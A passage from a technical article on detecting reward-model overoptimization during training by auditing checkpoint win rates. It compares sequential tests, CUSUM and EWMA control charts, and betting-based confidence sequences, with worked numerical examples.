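| 2 | 1 in 6 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 in 120 | 23% |
| 5 | 1 in 720 | 4% |

(Tied scores, which occur about 6% of the time between neighbouring audits of 100 labels, make the true figures slightly lower.)

Collecting more labels does not help, because the false-alarm rate does not depend on the size of the noise. With 10,000 labels per checkpoint, a healthy model whose win rate varies between 0.59 and 0.61 still produces two declines in a row one time in six. The rule does not use the size of each decline, which is most of the information in the audits.

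Waiting for five successive declines lowers the false-alarm rate to an acceptable 4%, but the rule then rarely detects real drift. With a drift of 0.01 per checkpoint and 100 labels, the chance of five successive declines at a given point is about 1 in 160. Over 20 checkpoints of drift, the rule would raise an alarm less than one time in ten.

Requiring several statistically significant results is better than counting declines because it takes the size of each fall into account. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows how to do this, using a looser threshold at each look because significance is required more than once.

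### The best-looking checkpoint

Repeated auditing also distorts the choice of which checkpoint to keep. When training stops, a developer will want to return to the checkpoint with the highest audit score. Because the audits are noisy, that score tends to overstate the checkpoint's true level, and with 40 checkpoints to choose from, the error is large.

In the running example, healthy audits scatter around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.054. The highest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best audit will therefore come out at about

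0.60 + 2.16 × 0.054 ≈ 0.72

The expected share of that lead that is real is the variance between checkpoints divided by the total variance, 0.0004/0.0029, or about 14%. This is the same calculation as for regressional Goodhart, with checkpoints in place of outputs and audit scores in place of the proxy. On average, the winning checkpoint's true win rate is about 0.616, so its audit score overstates that rate by 0.10.

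The developer can avoid this problem by using one set of labels to choose checkpoints and another to measure them. For instance, the developer could pick the three highest-scoring checkpoints, have graders label several hundred new outputs from each, and report only the scores from these new labels.

### Planning the looks in advance

Medical researchers faced the problem of repeated looks decades ago. A trial's supervisors examine the results several times so that they can stop early if a drug clearly works or harms patients. Group sequential designs allow this by fixing the number of looks beforehand and setting a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need, which keeps the chance of a false positive over the whole trial at 5%.

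DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe the two best-known designs. Both use a statistic calculated from all the data so far. If Z*(i) is the result from the i-th batch alone, in standard deviations, the statistic at look k is

Z(k) = (Z*(1) + ... + Z*(k)) / √k

Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks and a two-sided error of 5%, the threshold is a z-score of 2.41, compared with 1.96 for a single test. For ten looks, the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that a p-value threshold of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall error at 5%.

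O'Brien and Fleming's design starts with a very high threshold and lowers it at each look. With five looks, the threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Stopping early therefore requires very strong evidence, but the final test is almost as sensitive as a single test with no earlier looks.

A trial of the heart drug propranolol showed the value and the limits of these designs. Its supervisors planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. At the sixth, the statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and they stopped the trial nearly a year early. But they had scheduled their meetings by date, while the design assumed equal numbers of deaths between looks. The design also gave no threshold for an extra meeting.

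Lan and DeMets (1983) removed the need for a fixed timetable. Their method treats the 5% as a budget and uses a spending function to set how much of it the trial may have used by each stage. Let t be the fraction of the planned data collected so far, α the total error and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Two common choices are

- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z / √t), where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2
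- Pocock type: α(t) = α × log(1 + (e − 1)t)

At each look, the statistician calculates the threshold that brings the cumulative chance of a false positive up to α(t). The threshold depends on the past and current looks, but not on the timing of later ones. *Spending functions*, a chapter of the gsDesign software manual, gives an example with five planned looks. The trial holds its third look late, after 575 patients instead of 529, and skips the fourth. The third threshold falls from 2.69 to 2.59 and the final one from 2.03 to 2.01.

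This flexibility suits a training run, where graders may be late or a developer may want an extra audit after a worrying result. But choosing when to look based on the data weakens the guarantee. DeMets and Lan report that the effect is very small with these two functions, although someone trying hard to abuse a spending function could double the error rate.

### A boundary for the 40 audits

In the running example, the shortfall is how many more wins the model would need for a 60% win rate. A model with 570 wins after 1,000 labels has a shortfall of 30. The standard deviation of the shortfall, including checkpoint noise, is about 5.4 wins for a single audit and 5.4 × √40 ≈ 34 wins for the total over 40 audits.

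An O'Brien–Fleming boundary is simply a fixed limit on this total. The threshold for Z(k) shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but Z(k) is itself the total divided by √k and a constant, so the two square roots cancel. To find the limit b, suppose that the shortfall of a model with a true win rate of 0.60 reaches b at some checkpoint. From there it is as likely to grow as to shrink, so at least half of such runs end with a shortfall of b or more. It follows that

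P(shortfall ever reaches b) ≤ 2 × P(final shortfall is at least b)

A 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold b that the final shortfall exceeds with probability 2.5%, so b is 1.96 × 34 ≈ 67 wins. A more exact calculation for 40 separate looks gives about 64, so 67 is slightly cautious.

The corresponding Pocock boundary is about 2.5 standard deviations at every look. The table compares the two boundaries, with shares of the 5% budget calculated from the spending functions.

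| Checkpoint | O'Brien–Fleming limit (wins short) | Pocock limit (wins short) | False-alarm chance so far, O'Brien–Fleming | False-alarm chance so far, Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 43 | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 67 | 60 | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 30 | 67 | 74 | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 40 | 67 | 85 | 5% | 5% |

A drift of 0.01 per checkpoint lowers the expected number of wins by one at the first affected audit, two at the second, and so on, for a total of 66 after 11 audits. The O'Brien–Fleming alarm therefore typically comes about 11 checkpoints, or 550 training steps, after the drift begins. Pocock's boundary takes 8 or 9 checkpoints to raise an alarm if the drift starts at once, but 12 if it starts after checkpoint 20. Since overoptimization usually sets in after a period of real improvement, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary is the better choice here.

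The advantage over testing each audit separately is clearest for small, lasting drops. A drop from 0.60 to 0.57 means three fewer wins per audit and reaches the limit after about 22 audits. Separate tests would take about 150 audits on average.

### When a fixed plan works

A group sequential plan suits a training run whose length the developer has fixed in advance, for example because the compute budget allows only 2,000 steps. Anytime-valid methods have no planned end, so part of their false-alarm budget goes to checkpoints that such a run will never reach.

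This can greatly reduce power. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. Their method stops early once the data make it very likely that the full test would reject the null hypothesis. In their example, it detected a real effect 91% of the time with a maximum of 510 observations, while an anytime-valid likelihood-ratio test detected it 44% of the time. The effect in that example was constant from the first observation, so the gap could be quite different for a gradual drift.

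The design has used its whole false-alarm budget by checkpoint 40, and continuing to checkpoint 60 with the same limit of 67 roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* proves that no constant threshold, however strict, works for a test with no end date. A developer who might continue past step 2,000 should plan for the longest run they would consider, or use an anytime-valid method from the start.

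Baseline errors also cause more false alarms when they accumulate across checkpoints. If a baseline from five audits is one standard error (0.024) too high, a healthy model appears to fall 2.4 wins short at each audit and crosses the limit after 28 checkpoints. If the auditor reused the same 100 prompts at every checkpoint but took the baseline from different prompts, with ρ = 0.5 as before, about a third of healthy runs would end at least 67 wins short.

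The most serious problem for drift detection is that these designs look for an effect present from the beginning. In a drug trial, the drug either works or it doesn't, so researchers can use early patients' results to learn about later ones. But a model can improve for 1,000 steps and then deteriorate. Suppose it wins 65% of comparisons for the first 20 checkpoints, building up a surplus of 100 wins over the 60% line, and then drops to 55%. It now falls five wins short of the line at each audit, so the surplus lasts for the remaining 20 checkpoints. The run ends without an alarm, although the model has been well below its healthy win rate for half of training.

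## Control charts and CUSUM

Control charts largely avoid the problem of an early surplus of wins by giving old measurements less weight, or none. Three widely used kinds are Shewhart's chart, the exponentially weighted moving average and the cumulative sum (CUSUM).

All three compare each audit with a baseline, here the healthy win rate of 0.60. Let x_t be the audit score at checkpoint t. With the standard deviation of 0.054 for healthy audits, the standardised shortfall is

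z_t = (0.60 − x_t) / 0.054

so a score of 0.546 gives z = 1, and scores above 0.60 give negative values.

### Shewhart's chart

Shewhart's chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the baseline. An auditor looking for deterioration needs only the lower limit, which is the threshold of 0.44 from the previous section.

Earlier scores do not affect the alarm, so a surplus cannot delay it. But ignoring them discards most of the evidence about a small, lasting fall. If the true win rate drops by one standard deviation, to 0.546, each audit has a 2.3% chance of raising an alarm, so detection takes 44 audits on average, which is longer than the whole run. Detecting a drop to 0.44 takes only two audits.

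Engineers sometimes add pattern rules, such as raising an alarm after seven consecutive points on the same side of the baseline. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such rules greatly increase false alarms. In the example, about one healthy run in eight would have seven consecutive scores below 0.60, ignoring ties.

The simple control chart is still hard to improve on for detecting a sudden collapse. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs that, for a given rate of false alarms, the chart maximises the chance of catching a change at the moment it happens.

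### The moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps some memory of earlier audits. Roberts introduced it in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. Starting from A_0 = 0.60, the auditor updates the average after each audit:

A_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)A_{t−1}

With λ = 0.2, the newest score has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. Setting λ = 1 gives Shewhart's chart, while a λ near zero spreads the weight almost evenly over a long history.

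The alarm sounds when A_t falls below

0.60 − L × 0.054 × √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] )

where L sets the strictness. The term in square brackets tightens the limit for the first few audits, when the average has had little time to vary. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit starts at 0.568 and settles at 0.547.

Suppose again that the model wins 65% of comparisons for 20 checkpoints and then 55%. The average should fall below 0.60 by the fourth audit after the drop. By the tenth, scores from before the drop have only 11% of the weight.

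The EWMA also estimates the current win rate, but it lags behind a steady decline. With λ = 0.2 and a fall of 0.01 per checkpoint, the overestimate grows to 0.04.

### Page's cumulative sum

Page's CUSUM, published in 1954, adds up shortfalls but never lets the sum go below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

The allowance k makes the sum tend downwards in a healthy run. With k = 0.5, only a score below 0.573 raises the sum, because that is half a standard deviation (0.027) below the healthy mean. Measured in wins, each audit adds 57.3 minus the number of wins, and a threshold of h = 4 corresponds to 21.6 wins.

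The twelve scores below are invented, with a true win rate of 0.60 for the first five checkpoints and 0.54 from the sixth onwards.

| Audit | Score | z | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.56 | 0 | 0.606 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −0.74 | 0 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.598 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.598 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.584 |
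| 8 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.580 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 2.04 | 2.57 | 0.562 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 3.19 | 0.557 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 3.61 | 0.556 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 2.04 | 5.15 | 0.543 |

At audit 3, a poor score raises the sum to 1.04. The next score is good, and 1.04 − 0.74 − 0.5 is negative, so the sum returns to zero. From audit 7 onwards every score is below 0.573, and the sum passes 4 at audit 12. The EWMA crosses its limit of 0.547 at the same audit. Shewhart's chart raises no alarm, because no score comes near 0.44. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary from the previous section raises no alarm either, because the model is only 47 wins short of 60% and the limit is 67.

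Resetting the sum to zero removes the problem of the surplus. In the run that drops from 65% to 55%, the sum stays near zero during the good period. Even with a stricter threshold of h = 5, the alarm comes on average about 12 audits after the drop, with eight checkpoints left.

### Run lengths and the risk in one run

The choice of h depends on how often false alarms are acceptable in healthy runs. The manual for the statistics software SAS tabulates average run lengths for one-sided CUSUMs, assuming normally distributed data and a sum that starts at zero. The table below gives the manual's figures for k = 0.5 alongside those for Shewhart's chart, which follow from the normal distribution.

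| True win rate | Fall in standard deviations | Shewhart, 3 standard deviations | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0 | 741 | 335 | 931 |
| 0.587 | 0.25 | 336 | 77 | 142 |
| 0.573 | 0.5 | 161 | 27 | 38 |
| 0.546 | 1 | 44 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.492 | 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.438 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The first row is the ARL to a false alarm, and the others are average detection times. With h = 5, the CUSUM has fewer false alarms than Shewhart's chart and detects a fall of one standard deviation about four times as fast. Shewhart's chart is faster only for very large falls.

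An ARL of 335 sounds safe for a run of 40 checkpoints, but it is an average, and many false alarms come much earlier. If a healthy run has roughly the same small chance of a false alarm at every audit, then

chance of a false alarm in 40 audits ≈ 1 − exp(−40 / ARL)

An ARL of 200 therefore gives a false alarm in about 18% of healthy runs. The risk is about 11% with h = 4 and 4% with h = 5. To keep it at 5%, the ARL has to be 40 / −log(0.95) ≈ 780, which needs h of about 4.8. (These figures are slightly cautious for a CUSUM, because the sum needs a few audits to build up from zero.)

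The literature mostly deals with monitoring with no planned end, so it mostly uses the average run length (ARL). Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the time of the change is unknown and not random. A healthy run of fixed length does have a well-defined false-alarm probability.

The CUSUM is sensitive to small shifts, so it is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. A baseline estimated from five audits has a standard error of 0.024. If the auditor sets the baseline too high by that amount, the ARL with h = 5 falls from 931 to about 47.

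EWMA and CUSUM charts perform almost identically when their false-alarm rates match. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares two-sided versions, each with an in-control ARL of 465. Both take an average of 10.4 measurements to detect a shift of one standard deviation. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM takes 38 and the EWMA takes 40. Either chart can signal first in a single series. In the chapter's example, the EWMA raises an alarm two measurements before the CUSUM. In a 16-value example from Montana State University, both raise an alarm at the last value.

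Shewhart's chart reacts faster than a CUSUM to a collapse, so engineers often run the two together. The usual limit of three standard deviations would add a false-alarm risk of about 5% per run. A limit of 3.5 standard deviations, or a score of about 0.41, adds less than 1% and still catches a collapse.

Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, similarly recommend using different methods for different tasks when monitoring medical AI. They found three-standard-deviation limits best for spotting individual unsuitable images, and CUSUM best for detecting subtle changes that persist. In a simulated stream of 100 chest X-rays a day, their system detected a rise in the share of unsuitable images from 0–1% to 3–5% within two days. They monitored a model's inputs, which a computer can score, so they avoided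 the cost and noise of human grades.

### Where the formula comes from

Page's rule looks improvised, but it follows from a standard way of weighing evidence. Suppose that healthy audits have probability density f₀ and audits after the change have density f₁. The log-likelihood ratio of one audit is

ℓ_t = log( f₁(z_t) / f₀(z_t) )

It is positive when the score is more typical of a degraded model than of a healthy one. If z_t is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean jumps from 0 to δ, this becomes

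ℓ_t = δz_t − δ²/2 = δ(z_t − δ/2)

On average ℓ_t is −δ²/2 before the change and +δ²/2 after it. (The size of this average, δ²/2, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.)

An auditor who knew that the change began at checkpoint j would add up ℓ_j to ℓ_t. Without knowing j, the auditor can try every starting point and keep the largest total:

W_t = max over j of (ℓ_j + ... + ℓ_t), or 0 if every total is negative

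There is no need to redo the search at each audit. If yesterday's best total is positive, it pays to extend it, and if it has gone negative, it is better to start afresh. Hence

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t)

Dividing by δ gives Page's formula with k = δ/2 and h = b/δ, where b is the threshold on the log-likelihood scale. So k should be half the fall the auditor most wants to detect, or 0.5 for a fall of one standard deviation.

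With δ = 1 the two scales coincide, so the value of 5.15 at audit 12 means that the scores since audit 7 are e^5.15 ≈ 170 times as probable under a fall of one standard deviation as under a healthy model. This does not make the odds 170 to 1 against the model, because the calculation picks the starting point that gives the largest ratio.

The derivation also gives a detection time of about 10 audits, because after the change W_t gains δ²/2 = 0.5 per audit on average and must reach b = 5. The published figure is 10.4.

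For win/loss labels, the auditor can use the exact probabilities instead of a normal approximation. To test for a fall from 0.60 to 0.55, each win adds log(0.55/0.60) = −0.087 and each loss adds log(0.45/0.40) = 0.118. A batch of 100 labels raises the sum if it contains 57 wins or fewer, which is almost the same dividing line as before. But this version assumes label noise is the only source of variation, so it raises too many false alarms if healthy checkpoints also differ from one another.

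### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that Shewhart and Page wanted charts that were easy to use and worked well, and did not try to prove them optimal. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) gave the first such proof for CUSUM, 17 years after Page's paper.

No rule can be the fastest for every time of change, so Lorden compared worst cases. He measured each rule by its delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable earlier measurements, averaged over the measurements that follow. Among all rules with an ARL of at least γ, CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the best achievable as γ grows. Moustakides (1986) strengthened this result in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proving that no rule with the same ARL as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case delay, whatever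 the value of γ.

A CUSUM takes longest on average to detect a change that starts when the sum is at zero, for example after a series of good scores. The SAS table also starts the sum at zero, so the detection times quoted above are already worst-case averages.

The proofs assume that the measurements are independent, that the auditor knows their exact distribution before and after the change, and that the change is abrupt and permanent. Audits of a training run can violate each of these assumptions. Reused prompts make the scores dependent. The auditor has to estimate the baseline and guess how far quality will fall. Overoptimization typically lowers quality gradually.

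The SAS table shows what a wrong guess costs. These three charts have broadly similar ARLs but suit falls of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations:

| Fall in standard deviations | k = 0.25, h = 8 | k = 0.5, h = 5 | k = 1, h = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 737 | 931 | 716 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 142 | 206 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 38 | 68 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The choice of k changes the delay by at most three audits for falls of one or two standard deviations. It matters much more for a fall of half a standard deviation, which the chart with k = 1 would probably miss in a 40-checkpoint run. An auditor who is unsure should therefore err toward a smaller k.

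### The Shiryaev–Roberts alternative

CUSUM keeps only the most suspicious starting point. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them, which again reduces to a simple update:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × exp(ℓ_t), starting from R_0 = 0

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay when the real change comes only after a long period of monitoring, with many false alarms and a restart after each one.

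Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated both delays for normal data. With an ARL of 1,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, the worst-case delay was 10.3 measurements for CUSUM and 11.1 for Shiryaev–Roberts. For the distant change, the delays were 9.8 and 9.6. The difference was large only for tiny shifts. At a tenth of a standard deviation, the worst-case delays were 243 and 299, both too long to be useful in a run of 40 checkpoints.

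So the choice makes little difference here, but CUSUM has a practical advantage because the last checkpoint where its statistic was zero also gives an estimate of when the decline began.

### When the decline is gradual

Under a steady decline, the later audits provide much more evidence than the early ones, which provide almost none. This narrows the gap between the charts, because Shewhart's chart becomes more sensitive as the fall grows. Engineers have studied this case since the 1980s because tools also wear down gradually. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) compared Shewhart's chart with and without pattern rules, CUSUM, EWMA and a generalised chart when the mean changes linearly. Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024) provides free software that calculates run lengths for EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts under such a drift.

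In the running example, a fall in win rate of 0.01 per checkpoint is 0.185 standard deviations. Counting from the first affected audit, Shewhart's chart takes about 12 audits on average to raise an alarm, while the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 9, according to a numerical approximation. An alarm 150 training steps earlier is useful, but this advantage is much smaller than the fourfold one for an abrupt fall of one standard deviation. If the win rate falls by 0.05 per checkpoint, both charts need between three and four audits.

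The CUSUM responds slowly at the start of a drift because of its allowance. The true win rate has to fall by 0.027 before the sum tends to rise, which takes three checkpoints at this drift rate.

A chart designed for a trend can use the shape of the decline. If the fall begins at checkpoint j and grows by d standard deviations per checkpoint, the expected shortfall at checkpoint i is m_i = d(i − j + 1), and the evidence is the sum of m_i z_i − m_i²/2 from i = j to t. Later audits have more weight because the expected fall is larger. The auditor calculates this sum for every possible j and d and raises an alarm when the largest value passes a threshold. This method has no one-line update, but a computer can easily check 40 starting points.

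Charts of this kind have the best overall performance against linear drifts when the required ARL is very large. At the ARLs common in practice they still do well, as does a generalised EWMA that combines many values of λ. Both detect drifts across a range of rates, which matters because the auditor doesn't know the rate beforehand. For a first audit, though, an ordinary CUSUM is easier to explain and check, and published tables make its threshold easy to set.

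### After an alarm

An alarm is a reason to pause training and collect more labels. With h = 4, about one healthy run in nine triggers an alarm. The auditor can grade 400 new outputs from the current checkpoint, which gives a label standard error of 0.025. The auditor can also mix in some outputs from an early checkpoint to check whether the graders have become stricter.

New labels are also necessary to measure the fall. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a formula for estimating the current mean from a CUSUM at the time of the alarm. With N for the number of audits since the last zero, the version for a falling win rate is

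0.60 − 0.054 × (k + S_t / N)

In the worked example, S_12 = 5.15 and N = 6, so the estimate is 0.527, which is the average of the last six scores. This is lower than the true rate of 0.54. Such estimates tend to exaggerate the fall because scores that are low by chance make an alarm more likely.

The estimated onset is just after the last zero, because in the likelihood derivation the sum runs from the starting point that best explains the data, which is also just after the last zero. The manual for JMP, another statistics package, describes a visual equivalent, which is to look for the change in slope on a plot of the plain cumulative sum. In the worked example, the last zero is at audit 6, so the estimated onset is checkpoint 7. The true onset was checkpoint 6, where a lucky score of 0.60 kept the sum at zero.

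The error can be much larger. In the example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the mean rises at the eighth measurement, but the sum has been above zero since the second, so dating the change from when the sum left zero puts it six measurements too early. Gradual drift pushes the estimate later, since the sum tends to rise only once the drift exceeds the allowance.

The estimated onset should therefore only guide the search for a checkpoint to return to. After the alarm at checkpoint 12, an auditor might grade 500 new outputs from each of checkpoints 3, 5 and 7. The difference between two checkpoints' average grades has a label standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a fall of 0.06 more often than not. If the results are close, the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice, though it means repeating more training. Returning to checkpoint 5, for example, discards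 350 steps. The exact choice matters less when the drift is slow, because the average grade has fallen by only 0.02 two checkpoints after the onset.

Resuming training with the same proxy would probably lead to the same decline. The developer first has to correct the proxy, for example by collecting new preference labels on the outputs it overrated and retraining the reward model. Any chart of the proxy–gold gap or of ranking agreement then needs a new baseline, because the proxy has changed. The gold win rate still has the same meaning, so 0.60 can remain the minimum. If training with the corrected proxy raises the win rate well above 0.60, the auditor should raise the baseline and restart the sum once several audits have confirmed the improvement.

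The chart should be especially sensitive just after the restart, since the correction may not have worked. In 1982, Lucas and Crosier suggested starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.4 on a two-sided chart with h = 5, while the ARL when there is no shift falls only from 465 to 430.

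The small change in ARL understates the added risk of a false alarm in a short run, because nearly all the extra false alarms come in the first few audits. On a one-sided chart, the head start raises the chance of a false alarm over 40 checkpoints from about 4% to about 8%. That increase is acceptable after a real alarm, when a continuing decline is much more likely than it was at the beginning of training.

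## Confidence sequences and e-processes

The thresholds in control-chart tables assume normally distributed scores with a known spread. Anytime-valid tests don't need that assumption, and their guarantee holds for any labels between 0 and 1, no matter how often people check the results or when they stop. The simplest of these tests is a bet against the model.

### Betting against the model

An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each label arrives, the bettor chooses a stake λ. The label y (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) then multiplies the wealth by

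1 + λ(q − y)

where q is the lowest acceptable win rate. With q = 0.60 and λ = 0.4, a loss for the model multiplies the wealth by 1.24 and a win multiplies it by 0.84. The stake must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − q) = 2.5, because a larger one could make the wealth negative.

Let p be the chance of a win, given everything seen so far. The multiplier then averages

1 + λ(q − p)

which is at most 1 whenever p is at least q. In the example with p = 0.60, the average is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 1.24 = 1. No strategy can make the expected wealth grow while the model is good enough, provided the bettor fixes λ before seeing the label. (A bettor who could choose λ afterwards would bet only on the losses.) The win rate may vary as long as it never drops below q. Reusing prompts can break this condition, because a prompt the model lost last time probably has a lower chance of a win this time.

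In 1939 Jean Ville proved what is now called Ville's inequality:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the bettor stops when their wealth reaches 20. Their expected wealth on stopping is at most 1, and wealth is never negative, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has a false-alarm risk of at most 5%, even in a run with no planned end. The bettor's wealth is an example of an e-process, which is any non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if the null hypothesis is true.

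If the model has become worse, the wealth tends to grow. Let Δ = q − p be the shortfall. Since log(1 + x) is roughly x − x²/2, each label adds on average about

λΔ − λ²σ²/2

to the log of the wealth. The best stake is λ = Δ/σ², which gives a growth of Δ²/(2σ²). For a shortfall of 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the best stake is 0.4 and the log wealth grows by 0.02 per label. It has to reach log 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 150 labels, or one and a half audits. The number varies widely by luck, with a standard deviation of about 120 labels. Half the shortfall would take four times as many labels.

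The bettor doesn't know the shortfall in advance, and too large a stake can be ruinous. With λ = 1, the wealth would shrink by about 2% per label even though the model now wins only half its comparisons. The bettor can either estimate the shortfall from earlier labels and set λ accordingly, or divide the initial wealth among several stakes. With five equal shares, the best one has to grow a hundredfold instead of twentyfold, which takes about 80 more labels.

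### A margin for checkpoint noise

In the running example, checkpoint noise (ω = 0.02) puts about half of the healthy checkpoints slightly below 0.60, and the odds favour the bettor on all 100 labels from such a checkpoint. With λ = 0.4, expected wealth grows by more than a third per audit even in a healthy run, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

Lowering q slightly restores the guarantee. If the checkpoint fluctuations are independent and roughly normal, the necessary margin is

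nλω²/2 = 100 × 0.4 × 0.0004 / 2 = 0.008

With q = 0.592, the expected wealth at the end of each audit is again at most 1. Detecting a fall to 0.50 now takes about 175 labels instead of 150. The required margin grows with the number of labels per checkpoint, and at the same stake it would be 0.04 for 500 labels.

### From a bet to an interval

The auditor can use the same bets to estimate the win rate. For every candidate value m between 0 and 1, two hypothetical bettors split a starting wealth of 1. One bets that the true rate is below m, and the other bets that it is above. The auditor rules out m once their combined wealth reaches 20. The values that remain at each moment form a confidence sequence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed this construction in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*.

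An ordinary 95% interval and a 95% confidence sequence make different promises:

- ordinary interval: for any one n chosen in advance, the interval after n labels contains the true mean with probability 95%
- confidence sequence: with probability 95%, every interval in the series contains the true mean

Ordinary confidence intervals, like ordinary tests, fail under repeated looks. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated 1,000 series of 1,000 win/loss results with a true mean of 0.60 and kept updating a lower bound on the mean. The textbook bound's error rate soon exceeded its nominal 10%, while the betting bound's error rate stayed within that limit.

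The stronger promise requires wider intervals. A standard confidence sequence for labels between 0 and 1, which averages over many possible stakes, has a half-width of

(σ/n) × √( (n + r) × log( (n + r) / (rα²) ) )

with σ = 0.5 and a tuning constant r. Setting r = 125 works best at around 1,000 labels and gives these 95% half-widths:

| Labels so far | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
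| 100 | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 2,500 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 4,000 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

After the first few audits, the confidence sequence is about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary confidence interval, so it needs about two and a half times as many labels to match the interval's precision.

In theory this ratio grows, but very slowly. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that, at best, an ordinary interval shrinks like √(log(1/α)/n) and a confidence sequence like √((log(1/α) + log log n)/n). At 4,000 labels, log log n is 2.1. Dividing the error budget among all the looks would replace log log n with a term of order log n, which is 8.3.

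*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) covers much more general data, including unbounded measurements. For bounded labels, the main refinement is to adapt to the variance. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's interval uses the largest possible variance, 1/4. This barely widens the interval at a win rate of 0.60, but at 0.95 an interval that adapts to the variance can be less than half as wide.

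### When the win rate moves

The estimates above assume a fixed win rate, but drift means the rate changes. Once it has changed, no single candidate m is correct for the whole series. A betting confidence sequence may stay near the old rate for a long time, or may rule out every value and become empty.

Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that some other bounds remain valid when the mean moves. These bounds estimate the running average, meaning the average true win rate of all the outputs audited so far. But a running average dilutes late drift. Suppose the model wins 60% of comparisons for 20 checkpoints and 50% for the next five. The average over all 25 is

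(20 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.50) / 25 = 0.58

so a drop of 0.10 has moved it by only 0.02. The confidence sequence at that point extends 0.031 either side of its estimate, and its upper limit is still above 0.60. The limit typically falls below 0.60 only after nine checkpoints at the lower rate.

The single bet is even slower. With λ = 0.4, the log wealth falls by about 0.019 per label while the true rate is 0.60, reaching −37 after 20 healthy checkpoints. Rising from there to +3 takes about 2,000 labels, the rest of the run. A bettor who learns λ from past labels would lose far less, because they would stake almost nothing on a healthy model. But they would also be slow to raise the stake after the drop, because the 2,000 healthy labels would still dominate the estimate.

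An early surplus of wins caused the same problem for the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. CUSUM solves it by resetting to zero, and a betting test can solve it by giving the bettor new money.

### A new bet at every checkpoint

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, give the bettor an extra dollar at each step, to invest in a new bet that ignores all earlier data. If B_t is the product of the multipliers for the labels at checkpoint t, the total wealth is

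M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × B_t, starting from M_0 = 0

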